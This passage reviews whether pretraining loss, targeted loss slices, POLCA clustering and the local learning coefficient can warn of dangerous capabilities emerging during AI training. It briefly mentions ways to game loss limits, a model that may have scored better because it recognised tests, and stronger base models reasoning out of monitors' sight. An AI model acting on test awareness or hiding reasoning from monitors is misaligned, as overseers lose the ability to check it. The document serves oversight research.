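One explanation for the break is a backlog of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, beginning with a model known as Spud around March 2026. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. If it is right, the steep part of the curve should flatten once the backlog is used up.

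Anthropic's figures give this some support. By 机器之心's numbers, the loss of the company's models fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from then to its internal model of November. The rate roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose by a factor of seven. A moderate acceleration across the industry plus a backlog at OpenAI would fit both, although seven months is a short period for estimating a trend.

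The break could also be partly due to the measurement. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data, though thezvi doubts that this explains the shape. Ord also objects that the held-out text is code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. A fixed test set would then partly measure how closely the training data resembles it.

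Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided that problem by comparing models on benchmarks instead, because loss on a fixed dataset would not have been a fair test of models trained on different text. They trained small models with various combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If that also holds for large models, much of any fall in loss could depend on how well the new training data matches the test set. However, Ivanov computed loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, and the choice made little difference to the result.

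Cotra and Denain say that more data would help to interpret the break. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. A plot against release dates cannot do this.

### When the number changes and the ability doesn't

Davidmanheim objects that common limits on loss per token don't account for differences between tokenizers. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. For example, if two models each had a total loss of 200 nats on a page, but one tokenizer split it into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token would be 0.8 and 0.5 nats.

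Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes solves this problem, because that number doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Several OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment would be easy, and Ivanov also used tokenizer-independent losses. The problem can arise even when comparing one company's models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published chart may not correct for the change. Since the newer tokenizer generally uses fewer tokens, an uncorrected chart would understate the progress between those two models.

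A developer could also raise its model's loss deliberately. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test set makes the average loss infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Some changes that raise the loss also have legitimate purposes, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once.

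Kaplan has similar concerns. According to 机器之心, a developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format unlike the training data. Each change could worsen the measured loss without harming the final model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so this manipulation would cost almost nothing, whereas a developer that wanted a worse benchmark score would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect that others would notice egregious gaming and that developers could then amend the standard.

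A team monitoring its own training run has no reason to deceive itself unless an alarm would delay the company's product, but it can make all of these changes without meaning to mislead anyone. If an engineer adds a training objective mid-run, for example, the loss might rise, and a colleague who didn't know about the new objective might conclude that the model had become weaker.

### What a limit on loss might encourage

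Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. As evidence that this could be less safe, 机器之心 reports scores from an automated audit of four recent Claude models, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Heavy reinforcement learning can also amplify mistakes in the reward, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments where such mistakes might occur.

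Four models is a small sample, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it knew it was being tested. OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts this but expects the models used as monitors to become stronger too.

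Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss as better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing AI development. Companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then abandoned the limit, or somebody stole the methods, abilities could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

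The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because nobody in the exchange proposes relying on loss alone. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a benchmark index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Inside a single run

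Almost all of this evidence compares finished models, with one point per model. A monitoring team has a single model and a curve with thousands of points. Some of the objections don't apply in that case, because the tokenizer and the held-out text stay the same throughout a run, which makes the losses comparable. Xia and colleagues studied checkpoints, which are closer to the team's situation, and their results are fairly favourable to using loss as a general guide.

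A team can use the losses of its earlier models to estimate when a new run will go beyond its experience. Until the new model's loss falls below the previous record, the team has at least some experience of what models at that loss can do. Suppose the company's best earlier base model ended at 0.76, the new run should end at 0.73 after twelve weeks, and the loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3 and a floor of 0.60. The new model then reaches 0.76 halfway through and spends the last six weeks at losses where the company has no experience. The exponent and floor are only assumptions here, but the team can estimate the date from its own forecast before training starts. That date would be a sensible time to begin closer testing, if not earlier.

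Engineers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, towards the end of training, and the loss then falls faster for a while. This faster fall is not a sign of a sudden new ability. Briefly training an earlier checkpoint with a falling learning rate would also lower its loss, so the loss measured mid-run understates what somebody who stole that checkpoint could quickly get out of it.

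With these reservations, a smooth curve rules out the serious faults that engineers watch for, such as loss spikes or a long stretch in which the model stops learning. It also rules out a large, sudden gain across most kinds of text. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.143 nats in total between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, a drop of even a tenth of that between neighbouring checkpoints would be more than 100 times the error of a paired comparison on ten million tokens.

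A large gain that comes gradually leaves the curve smooth, so the team would notice it only by comparing the level of the loss with the forecast and with earlier models. If the loss reached 0.70 exactly on schedule, the shape of the curve would look no different that week, even if Pachocki is right about what happens at that level.

The overall loss could fall smoothly and match its forecast to three decimal places while the model gains a narrow ability that it lacked a week earlier. The ability may affect too few tokens to move the average. Or it may start improving quickly once the loss passes a threshold, as in the tasks that Du and colleagues studied, without any bend in the loss curve at that point.

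## Defining the event and building targeted loss slices

A model can gain a narrow ability while its overall loss stays on forecast. To notice this, a team has to decide in advance which ability it is looking for and measure the loss on text that the ability helps the model predict. The sensible order is to start with a threat, list the skills it needs, fix a test that defines when a model has the ability, and then collect text. Starting with the text usually produces a slice about a subject, such as chemistry, where the loss falls throughout training and nobody can tell which part of the fall matters.

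### From a threat to a list of skills

A useful description of a threat specifies who would do the harm, how, and what they lack today. Suppose a criminal group without expert programmers wants to break into hospital networks and encrypt patient records. The group must find a reachable machine, identify its software, find a flaw in that software, write a program that exploits the flaw, and get from there to the records.

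The team then asks which of these steps holds the group back, in line with the CSIS definition of a dangerous skill. Free tools already identify the software on a machine, so a model that can do this changes little. Turning a newly published flaw into a working attack is much harder for such a group, so the team should build a slice for this skill.

It also helps to have the company's previous model attempt the whole task and to record where it fails. If that model reads code well but can't write a working exploit, a slice for reading code has little left to detect. The most valuable slice covers whatever current models lack. Targeted slices offer little protection against a model completing the task by a route nobody listed, which might happen.

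### Fixing the onset in advance

The capability onset is the first point at which the model passes a fixed, absolute test. In the hospital example, the model might pass if it takes over at least 5 of 50 practice machines, without hints, at two consecutive checkpoints.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) uses a criterion of this form for small models that learn to copy repeated sequences. The event is an advantage of at least 2 nats on the repeated text in two consecutive tests. Howe first defined the event as reaching half of each run's own maximum score, but dropped that definition after it failed twice, once because an outlier late in a Pythia model's training distorted the maximum. A relative criterion would work even worse for a monitoring team, because nobody knows the maximum until the run ends. It would also record an onset at 1% success in a model that never succeeds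 at more than 2% of the tasks.

The second test guards against luck. A model with a true success rate of 5% on such machines will take over at least 5 of 50 at about one checkpoint in ten. If results at different checkpoints are independent, the chance that it does so at two given checkpoints in a row is about 1%.

The threshold should depend on how many times an attacker can try. At a 10% success rate, twenty independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, so a 50% threshold would detect the danger too late. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) also uses a low threshold for a different danger, the first time the rate of misaligned behaviour crosses 6%.

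The first crossing matters even if the ability later fades. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model partly lost its copying mechanism late in training, with a score that fell from 0.93 to 0.36. If that had been a dangerous ability, anyone with an earlier checkpoint would still have had access to it.

### How a metric can create or hide a jump

Suppose an attack needs a 30-token command that works only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole command right with probability p^30.

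| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all 30 tokens are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 74% |

More than half of the improvement in loss comes in the first step, when success rises only from 0.1% to 4%. The remaining 0.10 nats of improvement raise the success rate from 4% to 74%. As with the five-digit sums, a chart of it would show a flat line and then a steep climb. The flat part would look even flatter in a small test, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would most likely get none of 100 commands right.

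*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument against the claim that large models acquire abilities abruptly. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems seemed to jump with model size. The same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by the number of wrong digits, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the abrupt abilities others had reported on a large collection of benchmarks appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the right option in a multiple-choice question has the highest probability.

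Token errors are not independent, as the formula assumes, and this can matter a great deal. If commands are 30 tokens long, half of them are easy, and a model gets 99% of the tokens right in easy commands and 81% in hard ones, its average token accuracy is 90%. The formula converts that to a 4% success rate, but the model gets 37% of the commands completely right. The formula alone is therefore not a reliable way to convert the loss on a slice into a success rate.

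A smooth metric can also hide a real jump. Suppose 29 of the command's 30 tokens are routine and the other is the memory address that makes the exploit work. If the probability of the right address rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, but the average over the command falls by only 0.15. Averaging over the command's tokens dilutes the change, just as averaging over all tokens does in the overall loss.

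Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, avoid this by using the highest loss on any token in the answer, which is continuous but, like an exact match, depends on the weakest step. They trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split remained when they used the worst-token loss. They found a similar split in a language model with 0.5 billion weights after resetting its last layer in 80 different ways and retraining it, partly on multiple-choice questions. One group never learned to answer in the required format, and the runs also split into two groups by loss.

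Du and colleagues still found take-offs under continuous measures, including the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to make other jumps disappear. So only some jumps are artefacts of the measure, and a team has to check each task. Zhao and colleagues also found that chance can decide whether a particular run jumps, at least in small models. If an ability arrived gradually in the last run, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do so in the next.

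Whether a jump is "real" matters less for detecting danger than it seems. The all-or-nothing score is the right score for defining the onset, because a command with one wrong token doesn't open the hospital's network. Per-token loss is the better warning signal because it moves earlier. In the table, it has already halved by the time success reaches 4%.

### Choosing the text

The ideal slice consists of tokens that a model can predict only once it has the skill. Real slices fall short of this in different ways.

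| Kind of slice | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | All tokens in held-out security papers | Plenty of text and little work | Mostly reflects vocabulary and style |
| By skill | The line number of the flaw, in many kinds of program | Not tied to one subject | A model may be able to guess the token some other way |
| Reference solutions | An expert's complete exploit | Close to the task itself | Routine tokens dilute the signal |
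| Decisive tokens | The few tokens in that exploit where a mistake ruins it | Largest drop per token | Experts may pick the wrong tokens |

The domain-specific perplexity that the Frontier Model Forum recommends belongs in the first row and is a reasonable start.

To check whether a token depends on the skill, the team can write two versions of a document, one in which line 17 of a program contains a flaw and one in which line 17 is correct but line 23 contains a similar flaw. The surrounding report is identical up to the words "the flaw is on line". A model that has learned only how such reports are phrased will give "17" about the same probability in both versions, whereas a model that can find the flaw will change its prediction.

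*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu et al., 2024) defines task loss on reference solutions as the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. In one of its examples, the question describes a woman trying to bathe a dog, and the loss covers only the correct continuation, "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again".

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extend this to long solutions. They run an expert's written reasoning through the model once and record measures for each token, such as the loss, the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's token was among the model's top choices. They then average these over the tokens, giving more weight to some, such as rare ones. When they had to rank models on hard reasoning tasks with a single measure,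 they most often selected how frequently the model's first choice matched the expert's, weighted towards rare tokens. This makes sense, since predicting a common word such as "the" is little evidence that a model follows an argument.

If stronger and weaker models already exist, the team can also select tokens by comparing the models' losses on each one. Wang and colleagues sort tokens into those a model learns early, those it learns late and those it doesn't learn at all. The late tokens are promising, because tokens that earlier models learned in the first weeks can't be used to detect a new ability, and tokens that no model will ever predict, such as random serial numbers, only add noise. For a skill that no model yet has, experts must mark the decisive tokens. In either case, the team should choose tokens with one set of models and measure the slice on another. If it picks the tokens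 whose loss dropped most in an old run, part of those drops was luck, and the slice's loss will drop less in the new run.

### Comparing target and control

The loss on the target slice can also fall because the model is improving overall, the learning rate has come down, or the training data now include more code. A control slice is text that responds to these influences in the same way but does not need the skill.

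The number to watch is the excess drop, which is the fall in loss on the target slice minus the fall in loss on the control slice between the same two checkpoints. If the loss on the exploit slice falls by 0.09 nats and the loss on its control by 0.04, the excess drop is 0.05 nats.

The control tokens should come from the same kind of document as the target tokens and have a similar frequency and current loss. Current loss matters because a token's loss of 0.1 nats can fall by at most 0.1 nats, so a control full of easy tokens would make any target slice appear to improve by comparison.

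The choice of control also determines what the team can detect. Reports of bugs that don't affect security would closely match the exploit slice. But if the model becomes much better at understanding code in general, the loss on both slices falls and the excess drop stays near zero, even though the model may have become dangerous. A more distant control, such as technical manuals, would catch this but cause more false alarms, so it is safer to keep both.

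The team should also compare each new checkpoint with one from several weeks earlier. An excess drop of 0.01 nats per checkpoint may be too small to distinguish from noise, but after ten checkpoints it adds up to 0.10 nats. The team can test a pair of slices before relying on it by measuring the excess drop on checkpoints from an old model that never acquired the ability. The excess drop should stay near zero, and a steady drift means the slices are badly matched.

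### How much text is enough

Suppose the target slice has 20,000 tokens, and the change in loss between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the mean change would be 0.5/√20,000, or about 0.0035 nats.

But tokens in the same document tend to change together. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of the mean. For documents of m tokens each, with a correlation ρ between the changes within a document, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 500 documents of 40 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 5. The 20,000 tokens are then worth only 4,000 independent ones, and the error is

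0.5 × √(5/20,000) ≈ 0.008 nats

A drop of 0.05 nats is more than six times this error. If the control slice is the same size and its errors are independent, the error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 0.011 nats, and the drop is still 4.5 times that. Enlarging the control slice, which is usually easy, brings the error of the difference back towards 0.008 nats.

More tokens from the same documents would help very little. Taking 400 tokens from each of the 500 documents would make the slice ten times as large, but the design effect would rise to about 41, so the error would fall only from 0.008 to 0.007 nats. Using ten times as many documents instead would reduce the error to 0.0025 nats.

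Choosing better tokens helps more than either. An average drop of 0.05 nats could come from a drop of 2 nats on 500 of the 20,000 tokens. If the team could identify 50 of those 500, each in a separate document, their 2-nat drop would be 28 times the error.

These calculations cover only the error from having a limited amount of text, but the model also fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next. Bhagia and colleagues measured this over the last ten checkpoints of a model with 1.3 billion weights. On three of the tasks, the standard deviation of the task loss was between 0.006 and 0.012 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 0.015 to 0.03 nats per token, which is larger than the sampling error just calculated, and more text would not reduce it. Some of this noise should cancel between target and control, but how much has to be measured. The team should therefore estimate the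 noise from quiet stretches of its own runs and treat the formula as a lower limit on it.

### Does loss on answers predict success?

An excess drop is useful as a warning only if models with lower loss on the slice do better at the task. The closest evidence comes from research on forecasting benchmark scores, where the correct answers serve as the slice.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion weights and used them to predict the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They first predicted the task loss from model size and the amount of data, then converted it into accuracy with a fitted sigmoid. For each task, checkpoints from models of different sizes fell on much the same loss-to-accuracy curve. On four of eight multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the predictions for both models were within 2 percentage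 points. The average error across all eight was about 4 points, and tasks with noisier losses were generally harder to predict.

The curve relating loss to accuracy has to be fitted separately for each task, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also does. For some tasks, the relationship is weak. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tuned its tasks and prompts so that loss would predict accuracy. Even with this tuning, loss explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy in only 15 of 24 psychology experiments, compared with 16 of 17 regions in a survey of people's values.

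Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. They followed individual multiple-choice questions across five model families. In a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and the Brier score did not restore it. A slice can include tempting wrong answers too. In the example with the two line numbers, the team can track the gap between the log-probabilities of "17" and "23" as well as the loss on the right one.

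The link also weakens when forecasters extrapolate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the loss on answers fitted accuracy very well among the models they had already trained. But when they used results from smaller training budgets to predict accuracy at larger ones, predicting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy gave an average relative error of over 6%, compared with about 2% when they predicted accuracy directly from compute. They attribute this to errors in the predicted loss, which the second step amplifies. A monitoring team avoids that problem because it measures the current checkpoint's loss directly. But it still needs a curve relating loss to success, which it can only fit on models that already show some success.

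General loss predicts task performance less well than loss on answers does. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with pretraining loss on only 18. On the others, performance was noisy, jumped, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell. Switching the validation text from web text to code could reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better task performance at the same loss. This is a reason to choose slice text carefully and keep it fixed during a run.

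Keeping the individual token losses also helps. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and its predictions on 256,000 individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. Sigmoids based on the average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though they were given the true future loss. However, much of the network's advantage came from the earlier scores. On the harder school science questions, a version without any losses had an error of 1.57 points, against 1.41 for the full one. For an ability that hasn't appeared yet, the earlier scores are all close to zero and would help much less.

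Patel and colleagues come closest to the monitoring problem because they work within a single training run. From checkpoints in the first 80,000 steps of a model with 7 billion weights, they predicted its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million. Forecasts from their measures on reference solutions were off by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from a general loss. Their forecasts were better on seven of the ten benchmarks, but on another the error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the general loss. The researchers argue that a model can favour the right steps in an expert's solution well before it can solve the problem itself. An early warning depends on a signal like this. But they tested forecasts on only one model family and did not test tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

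None of these experiments involved a dangerous capability. They support using a slice to decide when to test a model more closely and to compare checkpoints of the same model, but not to determine exactly when a capability emerged or to declare a model safe because its loss on the slice is still high.

### How slices fail

If the text of a slice leaks into the training data, its loss falls because the model has memorised it. This looks like a new skill, because the control text hasn't leaked and its loss doesn't change. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suspected such contamination in one of their five model families, whose results differed slightly from the rest. A leak can also cause a missed alarm if the model memorises the text early, because the loss is then already too low to fall when the skill appears. The best protection is text that experts wrote for the slice and never published.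 For older text, the team can also measure the loss on a paraphrase, where memorised wording helps much less.

Developers may also remove hazardous text from the training data. A model that has never read about a pathogen will predict a paper on it badly, and the loss on a slice about that subject may stay high for the whole run. In an extreme case of this effect, models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on a filtered collection of web pages scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. The high loss isn't reassuring, because users can supply the missing facts by pasting a paper into the prompt. The team can imitate this by placing the relevant background before the slice text and measuring the loss only on tokens that require a conclusion from it.

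Slices also don't measure whether a model can recover from its own mistakes, though including transcripts in which experts make mistakes, notice them and recover can help a little. Finding out whether the model can carry out the whole task requires tests in which it performs the task itself.

False alarms increase with the number of slices. A team that tracks 50 slices over 200 checkpoints makes 10,000 comparisons. If it raises an alarm whenever an excess drop is more than three standard errors, it should expect 13 or 14 false alarms from sampling error alone. Raising the threshold to 4.3 standard errors reduces this to fewer than 0.1 per run. However, a real excess drop of 0.05 nats, with a standard error of 0.011, would then trigger the alarm only slightly more than half the time.

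A better solution is to keep a second pair of slices of the same size in reserve and use it only to confirm an alarm. If both pairs must exceed three times the error, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.02 per run, and the team still catches the 0.05-nat drop about 86% of the time. The reserve text doesn't protect against fluctuations in the model, since both pairs are evaluated with the same weights. To guard against those, the team has to check whether the drop is still there at the next checkpoint.

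The best reference solutions are also dangerous documents. A complete, correct protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible would make an excellent slice, but a thief could use it without any model, so writing it could create a greater danger than the one it tests for. In such cases the team would do better to use harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as troubleshooting a protocol for a benign virus, even though loss on those tasks measures the threat less directly.

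Where sensitive text is unavoidable, a few people can keep it on an isolated machine, run the checkpoints there and release only the average losses. They also have to keep the text out of the training data, ideally without showing it to the engineers who prepare those data. They can search the training data for copies on the isolated machine, or compare hashes, which are short codes computed from passages of text. Hashes match only exact copies, so they would miss a reworded version.

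## Searching for transitions that nobody named in advance

If a model acquires a skill that no one on the team listed, the loss on the tokens that need it may drop steeply while every loss slice stays flat. Some researchers therefore start from a large, unselected body of text. An algorithm groups the tokens on which the model changes in similar ways, and the researchers then look for what the tokens in each group have in common.

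### Clustering loss curves

The simplest version uses only per-token losses. The team puts them in a table with one row per held-out token and one column per checkpoint. A clustering algorithm then groups the tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes. For a million tokens and 200 checkpoints, the table takes up less than a gigabyte. Wang and colleagues have published a table like this for one million tokens, so anyone can try the method on data from a real training run.

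Tokens whose losses drop together may depend on the same skill, but the drops may also coincide by chance. If the drops for a million tokens were spread evenly over 100 distinguishable moments, 10,000 would occur at each moment. A skill that matters for one token in 100,000 would account for only ten of them, and timing alone could not separate those ten from the rest.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this kind of clustering on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add two three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. The loss curves separated the digits fairly well by position (thousands, hundreds, tens or ones), but not by whether they received a carry. In the purest cluster for carrying, 51.4% of the digits received a carry. Almost half of all tens and hundreds digits receive one, so this is little better than picking digits at random.

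The effect of learning to carry is hard to isolate because predicting a digit with a carry also requires other skills, such as ordinary addition in that position, and the digit's loss curve combines the effects of all of them.

### Splitting each loss curve by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation) to separate these effects. It treats the model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point, and POLCA calculates how much the movement in each of several directions changed the loss on each token.

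Suppose that between two checkpoints, movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.3 nats and movement in another raises it by the same amount. The token's ordinary loss curve is flat, but the curve for each direction changes.

The researchers first chose a set of directions. At regular intervals, they computed the direction in which the training loss curved most sharply, which is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They required each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, and collected 50 for the addition model. They expected sharp curvature to mark boundaries between different ways of answering. But training often just oscillates along such directions, so they discarded any direction along which the average loss rose over the run.

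Next, they divided up the change in loss. For token x, direction b and the checkpoints θ_t and θ_(t+1), the share that belongs to b is approximately

⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩ + ½ · λ · ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩²

The first term is the slope of the token's loss along b times the distance the weights moved along b. The second term corrects for curvature, where λ is an estimate of how sharply this token's loss curves along b. Adding up these shares over successive checkpoints gives one curve for each token and direction, called the projected loss.

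The researchers then clustered the projected losses separately for each direction. They left out tokens whose projected loss had risen, which made up almost half of the tokens on average, and the clustering algorithm also excluded curves that resembled no others. A token can belong to different clusters in different directions, so the method can handle tokens that take several skills to predict.

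Finally, they looked for the point of greatest acceleration, the time t at which

A(t) = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, where f is the curve and Δ is 100 training steps. They counted a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if this point came, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Share of carries in the purest carry cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
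|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss between checkpoints | 0.524 | 0% |
| Loss change allocated to single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 0.973 | 35.5% |

Random directions already give a purity of 0.902, so most of the improvement in purity seems to come from splitting the loss, whichever directions are used. Choosing high-curvature directions matters more for finding late changes. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because its score is the best from dozens of clusterings, whereas the ordinary loss was clustered only once. But POLCA's three purest carry clusters all scored above 0.9, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky cluster. The purest contained about 74% of the carries, excluding tokens the algorithm had set aside.

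The breakthrough count warrants more caution because every curve, even pure noise, has a point of greatest acceleration, and the rule sets no minimum size for the change. The low counts for ordinary loss and random directions suggest that noise alone doesn't explain the 35.5%, but an alarm would still need a minimum size. To give early warning, it would also need to use the minimum of A(t) instead of the maximum, because when a curve falls in a single step, A(t) is lowest where the drop begins and highest where it ends.

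The researchers also knew which digits had carries, and they tuned the clustering settings on this task. In a real search, nobody would know which of the many clusters mattered.

### Grammatical clusters in a Wikipedia model

Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million weights, which they trained on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They followed 12,600 held-out tokens along 30 directions and discarded four because average loss along them had risen. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 directions had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description.

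The researchers found these descriptions by using software to tag the part of speech of each token and the three tokens before it. They kept a label if one or two tags could describe 70% of the cluster, and refined it by reading the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, one cluster contained nouns in apposition, such as "her brother" in "Tom, her brother, left", and a second contained similar-looking phrases not in apposition, such as items in a list. As the projected loss of one of these two clusters fell, the other's rose.

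Some clusters changed abruptly while their ordinary loss curves were smooth. Clustering the ordinary curves had revealed only one fairly simple skill, completing nouns that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, and no breakthroughs except very early in training. This is good evidence that POLCA finds structure that is not visible in the ordinary loss. It is weaker evidence about the kinds of skill that appear abruptly, because labels based on parts of speech can only describe grammar. The researchers think the clusters they couldn't label probably contain other skills.

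A narrow skill would be much harder to find. The smallest cluster the algorithm could report had 300 tokens, or 2.4% of the text. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000, the team would need 30 million tokens to collect 300 examples, and those examples would still be a tiny fraction of the text. As a compromise, the team could name a broad field in advance, such as computer security, and search all held-out text in that field without labels, so it wouldn't have to name the skill.

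As published, POLCA works only after a training run has finished, because it uses the last checkpoint to decide which directions and tokens to keep, and it clusters complete curves. A team could repeat the analysis during training with the checkpoints saved so far. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test this, and the clusters might change each time.

The method is also hard to use on large models. Each direction has as many coordinates as the model has weights, so 50 directions for a model with a trillion weights would take up as much space as 50 copies of the model. The researchers could measure the small models every 20 steps in the addition task and every 200 steps on Wikipedia. They say the two main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models are computing the directions and saving checkpoints often enough. Directions that take less compute to find might work almost as well, but less frequent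 checkpoints would make the curves less detailed.

A more realistic use is to analyse an old run and turn its clusters into loss slices for the next one. The team would discover skills it hadn't thought of, provided the old model had learned them. A skill that appears for the first time in the new model would still go unnoticed.

### The local learning coefficient

Another approach examines the weights around a single checkpoint. In most neural networks, the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss. The local learning coefficient, usually written λ (unrelated to the λ in the POLCA formula), measures how freely they can do so.

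Near a checkpoint, the weight settings with a loss at most ε above the checkpoint's own form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If the loss rises as the square of the distance from the checkpoint in two weights, making ε 100 times smaller makes the region 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. If only one of the two weights affects the loss, the region is a strip that becomes only ten times narrower, so λ is ½. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance contributes ¼ to λ, and a direction with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A higher λ therefore means the data constrain more of the model's weights, which makes λ a measure of the model's complexity.

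Nobody can compute this volume directly for a language model, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. A program starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps that combine the gradient with random noise, while a restoring force pulls the weights back. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ is a constant that sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If most changes to the weights are harmless, the loss rises little during the walk and the estimate is low.

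Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ during the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They placed stage boundaries at plateaus in the λ curve and then checked what the model had learned in each stage.

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
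| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use each token's position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to make better use of earlier text |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. The method did not need a description of any of these abilities in advance. But the changes are all broad, and Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up as separate stages. A coefficient for the whole model can therefore miss narrow changes, much as the overall loss does. Researchers have since estimated the coefficient for single components and for particular kinds of text, which should make it more sensitive.

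The direction of change is also hard to interpret. λ fell while the heads that attend to the previous token were forming, so by this measure the model became simpler as it built part of an important mechanism.

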